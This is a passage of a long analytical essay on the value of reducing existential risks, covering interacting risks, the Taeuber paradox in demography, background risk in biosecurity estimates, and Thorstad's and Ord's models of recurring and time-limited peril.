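In their example, humanity faces two catastrophes, with a 4 per cent chance of surviving the first and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. Raising the first figure from 4 to 9 per cent increases that overall chance to 3.6 per cent, while raising the second from 40 to 80 per cent increases it only to 3.2 per cent. The five-point improvement is better because it more than doubles the overall chance, while the forty-point improvement only doubles it.

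Suppose the foundation's $100 million could cut A from 90 to 88 per cent or B from 5 to 1 per cent. The ratio for A is 0.10 ÷ 0.02, or 5, and for B it is 0.95 ÷ 0.04, or about 24. All the money should go to A, where it would add 1.9 percentage points to the odds of survival, compared with 0.4 for B. If the money could cut A by only 0.2 points, it would add just 0.19 points to the odds of survival, and B would be the better choice. The two options are equally good when the money can cut A by about 0.42 points.

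Ord suggests that if we have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world as a whole should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. Under that rule, A would get roughly $95 million of every $100 million. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for making hardly any effort to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce, even though he calls this a key consideration. The criticism matters here because changing that one estimate was enough to move the foundation's whole budget from A to B.

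People find this kind of allocation hard. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks. Participants rightly favoured risks that were cheaper to reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the catastrophes that humanity was least likely to survive. One version of the task included how much the full budget would multiply the odds of surviving each risk. Allocations were no better in that version, and 59 per cent of the people who took it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.

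The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on the overall risk, instead of a list of programmes with separate risk reductions. But they tested members of the public and told them that returns on spending never diminish, so officials with real budgets might behave differently.

This effect is small when every risk is small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed with a commenter that for risks of 10 per cent or less, the separate reductions can very nearly be added together. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, a small improvement against the first is worth only 10 per cent more than the same improvement against the second. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, which would reduce the value of work on pandemics by about a tenth. The reduction reaches nine-tenths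 only for someone who thinks AI is 90 per cent likely to destroy humanity.

### Why two successes are worth more than their sum

Suppose two independent risks each have a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, so the chance of survival is 25 per cent. Removing either risk raises that chance to 50 per cent, a gain of 25 points. Removing both raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 75 points, which is 25 more than the sum of the two separate gains. Economists would call the two reductions complements, because each is worth more when the other is also made.

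The effect is much larger with more risks. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilisation that faces several independent threats and doesn't know how hard each is to survive. Before looking at any evidence, it should give itself a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one. With ten such threats, its chance of surviving all of them is about one in a thousand. Removing the first threat doubles that chance but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the tenth, after the other nine have gone, adds 50 percentage points.

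The civilisation can't reach safety without the first success, but that success looks almost worthless when judged by itself. Its value depends on whether others will follow. If a government is about to solve A, work on B becomes ten times as valuable as it looked. So the foundation needs to estimate the risk from A that will remain after everyone else's work on it, which today's risk may not predict well.

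In the running example, removing B alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, removing A alone adds 85.5, and removing both adds 90.5. That is 4.5 points more than the two separate gains combined, and this extra gain comes only if both efforts succeed. A foundation working on B is betting on the possibility that someone deals with A, and it can make that bet even if it thinks this is unlikely.

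### Why curing cancer would add so few years

Demographers have a similar problem with causes of death, and they have real data. Cancer accounted for nearly 18 per cent of deaths in the United States when Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated the effect of eliminating it. At 1964 death rates, American men would have gained 2.265 years, or about 3 per cent of life expectancy at birth. Later estimates are somewhat larger. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, puts the gain at 3.25 years in Germany, and cites estimates of 3.6 years for girls and 4.1 for boys in the Netherlands, and two to three years in the United States.

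A cure for cancer would cut deaths by roughly 18 per cent in its first year, preventing about 350,000. But the people it saved would then grow older and develop heart disease and the other illnesses of old age, so how much the cure adds to life depends on how long it takes for something else to kill them. The Taeuber paradox, which Keyfitz named after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, is the conflict between the answer that a cure would cut deaths by 18 per cent and the answer that it would make no difference, since everyone dies of something.

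Earlier medical advances did much better on this measure. Tuberculosis and childbirth often killed people who would otherwise have lived for decades, whereas the main causes of death that remain in rich countries kill people at similar ages. If the risk of dying were the same at every age, removing 18 per cent of it would lengthen life by about 22 per cent. The actual gain is much smaller because death rates rise steeply with age.

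Causes of death show something like the complementarity of the 50 per cent risks. The gain from eliminating two causes together differs from the sum of the gains from eliminating each separately, and the value of dealing with cancer can rise as other causes recede. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* estimates that eliminating cancer would have added 2.02 years to Japanese men's life expectancy in 1965 and 3.84 years in 1995. By 1995, cancer had overtaken stroke as the cause whose elimination would add the most years. Some of the rise may reflect an increase in cancer itself, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

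The comparison with existential risk has limits. A person who escapes cancer is certain to die of something else within a few decades, but humanity could escape both A and B and face no comparable danger for a long time. Civilisations also don't necessarily become frailer with age. But in both cases, the value of preventing one disaster depends on what comes next and how soon, which can't be worked out from the share of deaths that disaster causes.

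### What changes if the risks are connected

The figure of 0.1 points for work on B came from assuming that A and B are independent. Demographers usually make the same assumption, and *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* describes it as necessary for calculations of this kind. Without it, taking a point off the risk of B could add anything from zero to a full point to the chance of survival. It adds nothing if B would strike only in worlds where A also strikes, because preventing B then never saves anyone for good, and a full point if B would strike only in the 10 per cent of worlds that escape A.

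Keyfitz suspected that people saved from cancer would be more vulnerable than average to other diseases, which would make the calculated gains upper limits. Something similar may be true of civilisations, since one careless enough to let an engineered plague escape is probably careless about other things too. More of B's risk would then fall in worlds that A destroys anyway, so work on B would be worth less than 0.1 points.

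Other connections push the value back up, or move it elsewhere.

**B may strike first.** The order of the catastrophes matters a great deal to people alive now, although it doesn't affect the product formula, which covers only whether humanity is still there at the end. Suppose B would come in ten years and A in fifty. Preventing B would give everyone another forty years even if A followed. For a steady population of eight billion, cutting the risk of B by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 40 × 8 billion, or 3.2 billion, expected years of life. That is tiny compared with Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, but a funder who cares mainly about the present generation would count those years in full.

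The extra forty years might also give people time to deal with A. Whether that raises the survival odds depends on what the 90 per cent figure is based on. If it already accounts for everything people would do about A in those decades, adding a benefit for the delay would count it twice. If it is based on effort staying at today's level, the delay has some further value.

**B may make A more likely.** An existential catastrophe leaves nobody to suffer the next one, so only a lesser version of B could have this effect. Suppose B is a nuclear war that kills everyone, and there is also a 20 per cent chance of a war that humanity survives. After the smaller war, hostile governments might rush to build dangerous weapons or AI. If A is 98 per cent likely after such a war and 88 per cent likely without one, its overall risk is the 90 per cent we started with. Halving the chance of the smaller war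 lowers A to 89 per cent, which raises the chance of survival by 0.95 percentage points. If the same diplomacy also cuts B from 5 to 4 per cent, the total gain is 1.06 points, nearly all of it from the effect on A.

**Surviving A may remove B.** *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that safe and powerful AI could in principle automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Suppose A is a takeover by AI, and a world that avoids it gets AI good enough to eliminate B. Survival then depends on avoiding A, and on avoiding B until that AI arrives. Work that would reduce the risk of B only after that date doesn't improve the odds. Someone who expects such AI soon should therefore prefer measures against B that take effect quickly, such as early warning of epidemics, to a thirty-year campaign for smaller nuclear arsenals. But AI might instead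 make engineered diseases easier to produce, which would raise the risk of B in the meantime.

**One measure may lower many risks.** Smoking contributes to many causes of death. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* finds that eliminating it would add 2.45 years to men's life expectancy, slightly more than Keyfitz's figure for curing every cancer, though the two figures come from different countries and periods. Keyfitz thought that if cancer and heart disease are both symptoms of ageing, then ageing is the proper target.

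Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose a target of this kind for humanity. They argue that improving collective intelligence, roughly how well groups of people think and decide together, would make the world more resilient to a wide variety of dangers. Suppose such a programme cut every risk by a tenth. A would fall from 90 to 81 per cent and B from 5 to 4.5, and the odds of survival would nearly double, from 9.5 to about 18.1 per cent. But the cut in A alone would have achieved 8.55 of the roughly 8.6 points gained. For a pessimist about A, a broad programme is therefore worth having mainly if it reduces A. Many programmes that make the world more resilient to disease and war might do very little about a hostile AI.

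### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

David Thorstad thinks that defenders of risk reduction have overlooked this problem in their published calculations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he counts ignoring background risk as one of the three mistakes. He gives the example of a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and accidental epidemics.

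Their imaginary programme costs $250 billion and cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of itself. They assume that an extinction would cost 10^16 years of life, from a population of ten billion lasting a million years. Dividing the cost by the expected number of life-years saved gives a price for each one. They used three models of how often biological catastrophes happen, and Thorstad recalculated the prices with the total existential risk from all sources set at 1 per cent and at 20 per cent a century:

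| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With total risk of 1% | With total risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $30 to $1,500 | $12,500 to $625,000 |

(The $5 in the first row looks like a slip, since the stated assumptions give 50 cents.)

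For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. At a total risk of 1 per cent, biosecurity does so for much less on two of the models. At 20 per cent, it clearly costs more than $100 per year of life on the models with lower estimates of biological risk, and could cost more or less than that on the most favourable model.

The price rises because humanity was never likely to survive the million years. If the danger returns at 20 per cent every century, humanity can expect to complete only about four more centuries, and a programme that prevents one plague saves only what is left of those. Thorstad's model differs from the foundation's in one assumption, that biological and other catastrophes never fall in the same century. Reducing the biological risk by one percentage point therefore reduces that century's total risk by a full point,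 and the work loses value only because of later dangers. In the running case, the work loses value immediately because A and B threaten the same period.

In both models, the value of work on one risk depends on the total risk. Someone who raises their estimate of total risk from 1 to 20 per cent because of news about AI must multiply the price of biosecurity by about 400 in the second row of the table, even though they have learned nothing new about disease. The total should also include risks that nobody has thought of yet, though any figure for them is a guess.

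Thorstad concludes that many people in these debates may have been arguing for their opponents' side, because the higher they estimate the background risk, the weaker they make the case for reducing any particular risk. This is correct for B, but it does not apply to A within a single period, because A is not part of the background risk when the money is spent on reducing A.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that background risk lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe, but argues that the value remains very large. Very advanced AI might almost eliminate the chance of extinction for billions of years. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a safe state is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were sure to follow. If the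 future might contain 10^52 people, a hundredth of that value is still enormous.

Whether a factor of 100 matters depends on how far the work outperformed the alternatives to begin with. It would raise the lowest cost in the table's second row from $18 to $1,800, which would make health charities more cost-effective. The reply works only if the future is far larger than the million years assumed in the biosecurity estimate. One commenter also objected that the reply changes the argument. Besides dangerous technology and a large future, the argument now requires a technology that can eliminate every other danger, which readers who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept.

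### Whether to watch for asteroids if AI is the likelier killer

Asteroid monitoring has become a test case because its effects are unusually easy to measure. MacAskill and fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost an expected fourteen cents for each life saved, nearly all of them future lives. Thorstad compares this with an estimate that saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs $5,000.

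Critics say the telescope example fails given what the people who use it believe. Many of those people expect advanced AI within decades and think it may well kill everyone. If it does, thirty years of searching for asteroids will have been for nothing. If it doesn't, the AI can presumably find asteroids better than we can. So, the critics argue, the telescopes protect a vast future only against an impact in the next few decades.

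The telescopes lose less of their value than this suggests. A 90 per cent chance of death by AI raises the cost of saving a life from fourteen cents to $1.40. If the original figure assumed a century of protection and only the first thirty years count, the cost rises to about $4.70. Without that second adjustment, the chance of death by AI would have to be about 99.997 per cent for the telescopes to cost as much per life saved as bed nets. The fourteen-cent figure is the weaker part of the case because it applies to the first surveys. Existing programmes may already meet most of the need, so another dollar today might do much less.

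Defenders of the asteroid example use it to show that at least one way of spending a dollar does more for the distant future than the best health charity does for the present. They think work on AI is better still, so most don't want to spend the money on asteroids. Critics answer that the example doesn't carry over to AI, because astronomers can predict an asteroid's path decades ahead and observing the asteroid doesn't change that path. Researchers disagree about whether some kinds of AI safety work, such as speeding up the development of supposedly safe systems, reduce the danger or add to it. A funder who accepts a 90 per cent risk from AI has good reason to consider AI work first, but still has to find a programme that lowers that risk.

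## The value of survival when the danger returns every century

The value of a programme that lowers the risk depends on what surviving this century is worth, which in turn depends on the centuries that follow. If only this century counts, halving a risk of 20 per cent does ten times as much good as halving a risk of 2 per cent. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this advantage disappears if the same danger returns every century. On many assumptions, the higher risk makes the programme less valuable.

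Toby Ord, one of the best-known defenders of existential risk reduction, built the model that Thorstad uses against the pessimists among those defenders. In an unpublished manuscript, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) judged the value of such work to be "large, but not overwhelming". He later put a short version of the model in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Tom Adamczewski, writing as Sittler (2018), explained the model at greater length and extended it in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad credited both men in an online version of his argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but Adamczewski replied in the comments that the model "is definitely the work of Ord".

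### The Simple Model

Thorstad calls it the Simple Model. It makes three assumptions:

- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- Humanity faces the same existential risk, r, in every century.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Let V be the expected value of the whole future, seen from the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and is then back where it started, with a future worth V ahead of it. So

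V = (1 − r)(v + V), and therefore V = v(1 − r)/r.

Adding up v(1 − r) for this century, v(1 − r)² for the next, and so on without end gives the same answer.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 such centuries. When the risk is high, most of that value also lies close to the present. By Sittler's formula, half of it lies in the next 69 centuries when the risk is 1 per cent, and in roughly the next three when the risk is 20 per cent.

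Many informal arguments for reducing existential risk omit this step and multiply the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance that it does. Sittler, following Ord, calls this the trivial model. The chance of reaching that potential is easy to confuse with the chance of surviving this century. Even if the risk were one in a million per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

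### What a lower risk this century is worth

Surviving this century secures the value of the century itself, v, and the value of the future after it, V. The total is v/r, where r is the risk per century. That equals the value of five centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, and fifty if it is 2 per cent.

Now suppose the foundation can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting any later century. The odds of survival rise by fr, so the gain is

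fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, or 0.5v, whatever the starting risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50v, so the value of the future rises from 49v to 49.5v.

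Harris, summarizing Thorstad's paper, explains the result without algebra. If the risk is high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so there is less to save. If the risk is low, there is much more to save, but halving the risk barely changes the chance of saving it. Ord looked for a level of risk in between at which halving it would be worth more and concluded, in a passage Sittler quotes, that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

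Under the formula, a programme aimed at this century alone can also be worth at most v, one extra century of human life, and only if it removes all of this century's risk. In Thorstad's example, an action that cuts the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century. With eight billion people alive, that is about ten months of one person's life, and lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

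For an absolute reduction, where f is a number of percentage points, the chance of survival rises by f and the gain is fv/r. Pessimism about the risk therefore greatly lowers the value of reducing it. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but 0.005v, a hundred times less, if it is 20 per cent. The extra chance of survival is the same in both cases, but survivors can expect a far shorter future when the risk is higher.

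Bostrom values a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, then under this formula, with his population of a billion, the same reduction is worth 10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives.

The foundation's position is worse still. A and B together leave a 9.5 per cent chance of survival, so the risk is 90.5 per cent. Suppose the period is a century and equally severe dangers return in every later one. Cutting A from 90 to 89 per cent adds 0.95 percentage points to the odds of survival, and surviving is worth v ÷ 0.905, barely more than v, the value of one century. The gain is therefore about 0.0105v, or roughly the value of one year of the world as it is. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent in every later century, the same cut would be worth 9.5v.

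### Relative or absolute reductions

Thorstad considers absolute reductions because a pessimist might object that the first comparison is unfair. Cutting risk from 20 to 10 per cent is probably harder than cutting it from 2 to 1, so perhaps the right comparison is between a cut from 20 to 19 and one from 2 to 1. This comparison is even worse for the pessimist, since a one-point reduction is worth 0.05v at the higher risk and 0.5v at the lower one.

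Sittler, again following Ord, thinks a relative reduction is the more natural measure, because each percentage point of risk should be harder to remove when few are left, just as the last few cases of a disease are the hardest to find. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán relaxes most of the model's other assumptions but keeps this one because it builds in diminishing returns.

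That is a reasonable default, though nobody has much evidence for it. Both formulas are cases of a more general one, in which the gain is the percentage points removed multiplied by v/r. Suppose $100 million would take a tenth of a point off a risk of 2 per cent. For the same money to do more good against a risk of 20 per cent, it would have to remove more than one point. This could happen if the risk were high because nobody had yet tried the obvious precautions. If it were high because rival governments were racing to build something dangerous, $100 million might remove much less than a point. So a pessimist who argues that high risk strengthens the case has to show that the points removed by a given effort grow faster than the risk itself.

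### If later centuries are worth more

The assumption that every century has the same value is hard to believe, and Thorstad calls it "bonkers" in the online version. Future centuries might hold more people, with longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* therefore lets the value of a century grow in several ways. The tenth century is worth 10v under linear growth, 100v under quadratic growth, and 1,000v under cubic growth. Growth would be roughly cubic if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, because the volume of a sphere increases with the cube of its radius.

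The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of itself.

| Growth in the value of a century | Value of a relative cut f | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

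Growth makes reducing existential risk more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds far more value when the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent should value the same reduction about 11,000 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2 per cent.

In all four formulas, the cut is worth f multiplied by the average value of the century in which catastrophe would strike. At a risk of 20 per cent, catastrophe comes on average in the fifth century. Under linear growth that century is worth 5v, so a cut of one tenth is worth 0.5v. At 0.2 per cent, catastrophe comes on average in the five-hundredth century, and the same cut is worth 50v. If all centuries are equally valuable, the date makes no difference, which is why r drops out of the Simple Model. Higher risk could make the cut more valuable only if some later centuries were worth less than earlier ones.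 That might happen if the world's population shrank, as the demographic models Thorstad cites project, but the work would then hardly be astronomically valuable.

Thorstad also reports a shortcut that the mathematician David Holmes pointed out to him. However the value of centuries changes over time, cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f is worth fr/(1 − r) times the value of the whole future. If the risk is 20 per cent and the cut is one tenth, the cut is worth a fortieth of the future's value. The cut therefore has astronomical value only if the future does, after allowing for the risk. Even if the value of a century grew with the fifth power of time, the cut would be worth about 24,000v. No agreed threshold makes a number astronomical, and 24,000 centuries of human life is a great deal, but it is tiny compared with the figures usual in these arguments.

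#### Faster growth

If the value of each century grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite even when the danger returns every century. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, growth of 25 per cent a century is enough, because it exactly offsets the risk. This is only about 0.22 per cent a year. Sittler notes that the world's population more than tripled in the last century.

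Thorstad answers that such growth cannot continue for ever. If income per head started at $12,000 and rose by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. Value also doesn't have to grow as fast as wealth. Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than Thorstad, but Thorstad doubts that Musk's well-being is a million times higher than his own.

These are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but they don't rule out very fast growth up to a limit. A commenter on Thorstad's online version suggested that value might follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly as people learned to use more energy and then levelling off. The commenter thought that limit might be more than a billion times the value of the present century. Thorstad replied that he had not considered this kind of growth explicitly.

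Reducing this century's risk can have astronomical value even if the risk in later centuries never falls. Suppose a century is now worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and the value of a century jumps to K times v when this one ends and stays there. A relative cut f in this century's risk is then worth about f(1 − r)Kv. If K is a billion and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth about 80 million v. Muñoz Morán finds something similar with a smoother growth curve. At a constant risk of about 20 per cent a century, reducing the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for one year is worth 0.0001 years of today's world if value stays constant, 0.07 years if it grows cubically, and 36 years if it follows an S-shaped curve.

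This is an exception to Thorstad's claim that pessimists can keep the astronomical value thesis only if the danger passes. How much it helps them depends on when the growth comes. If the billionfold jump came after 50 centuries instead of one, the same cut would be worth about 1,400v. After 100 centuries, the jump would add almost nothing, because humanity would almost certainly be gone by then. A pessimist who relies on this exception therefore has to expect an immense rise in the value of human life fairly soon. Even then, pessimism doesn't support the case, since the factor (1 − r) gets smaller as the risk rises.

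### Lowering the risk in every century

So far the foundation's work has affected only the present century, but some measures might last longer. Ord suggests that arms control developed for nuclear weapons might transfer to later dangers, and that stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arise.

Removing all risk for a few centuries makes only a modest difference. In the Simple Model, doing so for the next N centuries is worth Nv, because it guarantees those N centuries and then leaves humanity facing the same future as before.

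A more ambitious project would cut the risk by a fraction f in this century and every later one. The value of the future would rise from v(1 − r)/r to the same expression with (1 − f)r in place of r, and the difference is

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 5v, or five-ninths of v. This is less than the value of one century, which is surprisingly little for a permanent improvement in humanity's safety. The gain is small because the remaining risk of 18 per cent is still very high, and a civilisation facing it can expect only about four and a half centuries instead of four. Permanently halving the risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v, while permanently cutting it by 90 per cent adds 45v.

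In this version, the value grows without bound as f approaches 1. But the same proportional cut is again worth more to an optimist. Cutting a risk of 0.2 per cent by a tenth for ever is worth about 56v, a hundred times as much as the same cut to a risk of 20 per cent.

The comparison changes if the aim is to reach a particular level of safety. Bringing the risk down permanently to 0.1 per cent would be worth 995v starting from 20 per cent and 950v starting from 2 per cent. Harris argues that, in general, reaching a given low level of risk is about equally valuable from any starting point. The pessimist has much further to go, however, and must remove 99.5 per cent of the risk, compared with 95 per cent for the optimist.

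Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most programmes would last more than about 50 years. Political and technological changes would weaken them, and somebody else would probably have taken similar action eventually, so the foundation can claim credit only for the years until then. In the version with constant value and a risk of about 20 per cent a century, a small cut in risk that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts a single year. Extending the cut from 50 to 2,000 years multiplies its value by only about nine, because humanity is less likely to still exist to benefit from the later years of protection.

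### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The third assumption leaves out the existential catastrophes that people survive. Sittler divides these into catastrophes that make the future much smaller, such as never settling space, and those that make it much worse, such as a permanent dictatorship. Thorstad says in a footnote that including them might have interesting consequences but would not make risk reduction more important.

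A small change to the model at least partly supports him. Suppose that after a catastrophe each century is worth qv instead of nothing, until some very distant date when history would end anyway. The catastrophe then destroys (1 − q)v per century, and a relative cut f in the risk is worth f(1 − q)v, which still doesn't depend on the starting risk. If life under the permanent dictatorship is half as good as life now, the cut is worth half as much as it would be against extinction.

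The exception is a future worse than nothing. If each century after the catastrophe contained a thousand times as much bad as this one contains good, q would be −1,000 and the cut would be worth about 1,000fv. Someone who fears such futures has a reason to value prevention very highly, but that reason is how bad the outcome would be, and it would apply just as much if the outcome were unlikely.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, which summarises a book chapter by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, identifies an assumption in Parfit's comparison of the two wars: after a war that killed 99 per cent of people, the population would eventually return to the level it would have reached without the war. If it stayed permanently lower, every later century would be worth less, and the war would cause some of the enormous loss that Parfit's argument attributes only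 to extinction. A funder who doubts that humanity would recover therefore has reason to work on very large disasters as well as extinction.

The model also applies to work that improves the future without making survival more likely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many such projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value. At a risk of 20 per cent, making every century 10 per cent better would be worth a tenth of 4v, or 0.4v, which is four times the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. At 0.1 per cent, it would be worth about 100v. High risk therefore makes permanent improvements less valuable too, because humanity would have less time to enjoy them.

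### What the pessimist can still say

In a blog post about *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk at best "has no bearing on the astronomical value thesis", and on many assumptions greatly lowers the value of work to reduce that risk. This is correct if the value of each century is constant or growing and the work cuts risk by a given proportion. A higher estimate of risk in every century then never makes the same proportional cut more valuable, and makes it less valuable if later centuries are worth more than this one.

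But work to reduce existential risk can be an excellent use of money even if its value is far from astronomical. 80,000 Hours guessed that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With ten billion people, a century contains a trillion years of life. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, a one-point reduction is worth a twentieth of that, or 50 billion years of life, so each year costs $2. Thorstad's own figure for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. The two would be equally cost-effective if the 80,000 Hours guess were fifty times too generous, and it could easily be wrong by that much. The model puts a value on a given reduction in risk but doesn't estimate how large a reduction the money would achieve.

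The argument also doesn't show that the benefits to people alive now are too small to justify the work. In the Simple Model, the total gain is fv, of which frv comes in this century and f(1 − r)v comes later. The share that comes this century is therefore a thousandth when the risk is 0.1 per cent and a fifth when it is 20 per cent. Pessimism about the risk leaves the total unchanged but makes the near-term part much larger.

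*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that part separately, counting only people who are already alive. In its example, a programme costs $1 billion a year and lowers the risk over the century by a hundredth, from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Each year of life saved costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. If the risk were 20 per cent and the programme still removed a hundredth of it, it would save about twenty times as many years, and the mean cost would fall to roughly $460. A rich government might pay that to protect its own citizens, even if it ignored the distant future. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some programmes, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes.

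The argument also isn't evidence that the risk is low. A funder can't make their work matter more by lowering their estimate of the danger.

This result applies only to pessimists who expect the risk to be equally high in every century. In the formula fr × v/r, the first r is the risk in this century and the second is the risk in every later one. They cancel because the model assumes that they are equal. Published estimates such as Ord's one in six cover only the next hundred years. A reader of Thorstad's online version objected that he had attributed a view about every century to these forecasters. Thorstad agreed that his definition was a bit misleading, and said that his paper could be read as advising pessimists to believe that the danger will pass.

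## Whether the danger will pass

A pessimist may still be able to keep the astronomical value thesis if the danger is high now but will soon pass, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how short the dangerous period would have to be and how safe the world would have to be afterwards, then argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect either.

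### The time of perils model

Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, counting this one, with a risk of r in each. If humanity survives them all, the risk falls to a much lower level, the post-peril risk of s per century, and stays there. Every century is still worth v, so by the Simple Model's formula, the future after the danger has passed is worth S = v(1 − s)/s. If s is 0.01 per cent, S equals the value of 9,999 centuries like this one.

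Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f of itself is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The first part is what people gain during the perilous centuries, and it cannot exceed fv. Nearly all the value comes from the second part. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. To benefit from the safe future, which is worth S, humanity must also survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)^(N−1).

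With a risk of 20 per cent, two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01 per cent, a cut of one tenth is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999, or 160 centuries. Thorstad's table shows how quickly that figure falls under other assumptions:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
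| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's text gives 160v for a post-peril risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table both give 16v. The 0.1v in the right-hand column is the value of the same cut if the danger never passes. After 50 centuries at 20 per cent risk per century, there is almost no chance of reaching safety, so it makes almost no difference how good the safe future would be.

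Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the chance of surviving is about 4 in 10^36 whatever they do, and they would do better to make the remaining days pleasant. The daily risk is the same in both cases, so the person can't decide what to do from that risk alone.

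### When pessimism helps

Thorstad doesn't ask which level of risk makes reducing it most valuable, but we can calculate it from his formula. For a given proportional cut in risk and a given safe future, the main term depends on r(1 − r)^(N−1). Its slope is (1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr), which is positive when r is below 1/N and negative when r is above it, so the value peaks at r = 1/N. A higher estimate of the risk therefore strengthens the case for reducing it only up to 1/N, and weakens it beyond that.

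Here is the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with a post-peril risk of 0.01 per cent:

| Perilous centuries | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 90% | Peak at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 500v | 900v | 100% |
| 2 | 20v | 160v | 250v | 90v | 50% |
| 5 | 18v | 82v | 31v | 0.2v | 20% |
| 10 | 17v | 27v | 1.1v | 0.1v | 10% |

The quantity r(1 − r)^(N−1) is the probability that this century would bring a catastrophe and no other perilous century would. Preventing this century's catastrophe gets humanity to safety only in that case. The probability peaks at a risk between very low and very high because at very low risk there is usually no catastrophe to prevent, and at very high risk another usually follows.

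If the risk is 20 per cent a century, a further increase makes the work of reducing it more valuable if the danger lasts for two centuries, but less valuable if it lasts for ten. If only this century is perilous, the work keeps gaining value as the risk rises towards certainty. All this assumes that effort removes a fixed proportion of the risk. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, a higher risk leaves the main term unchanged when only this century is perilous and lowers it when the danger lasts longer.

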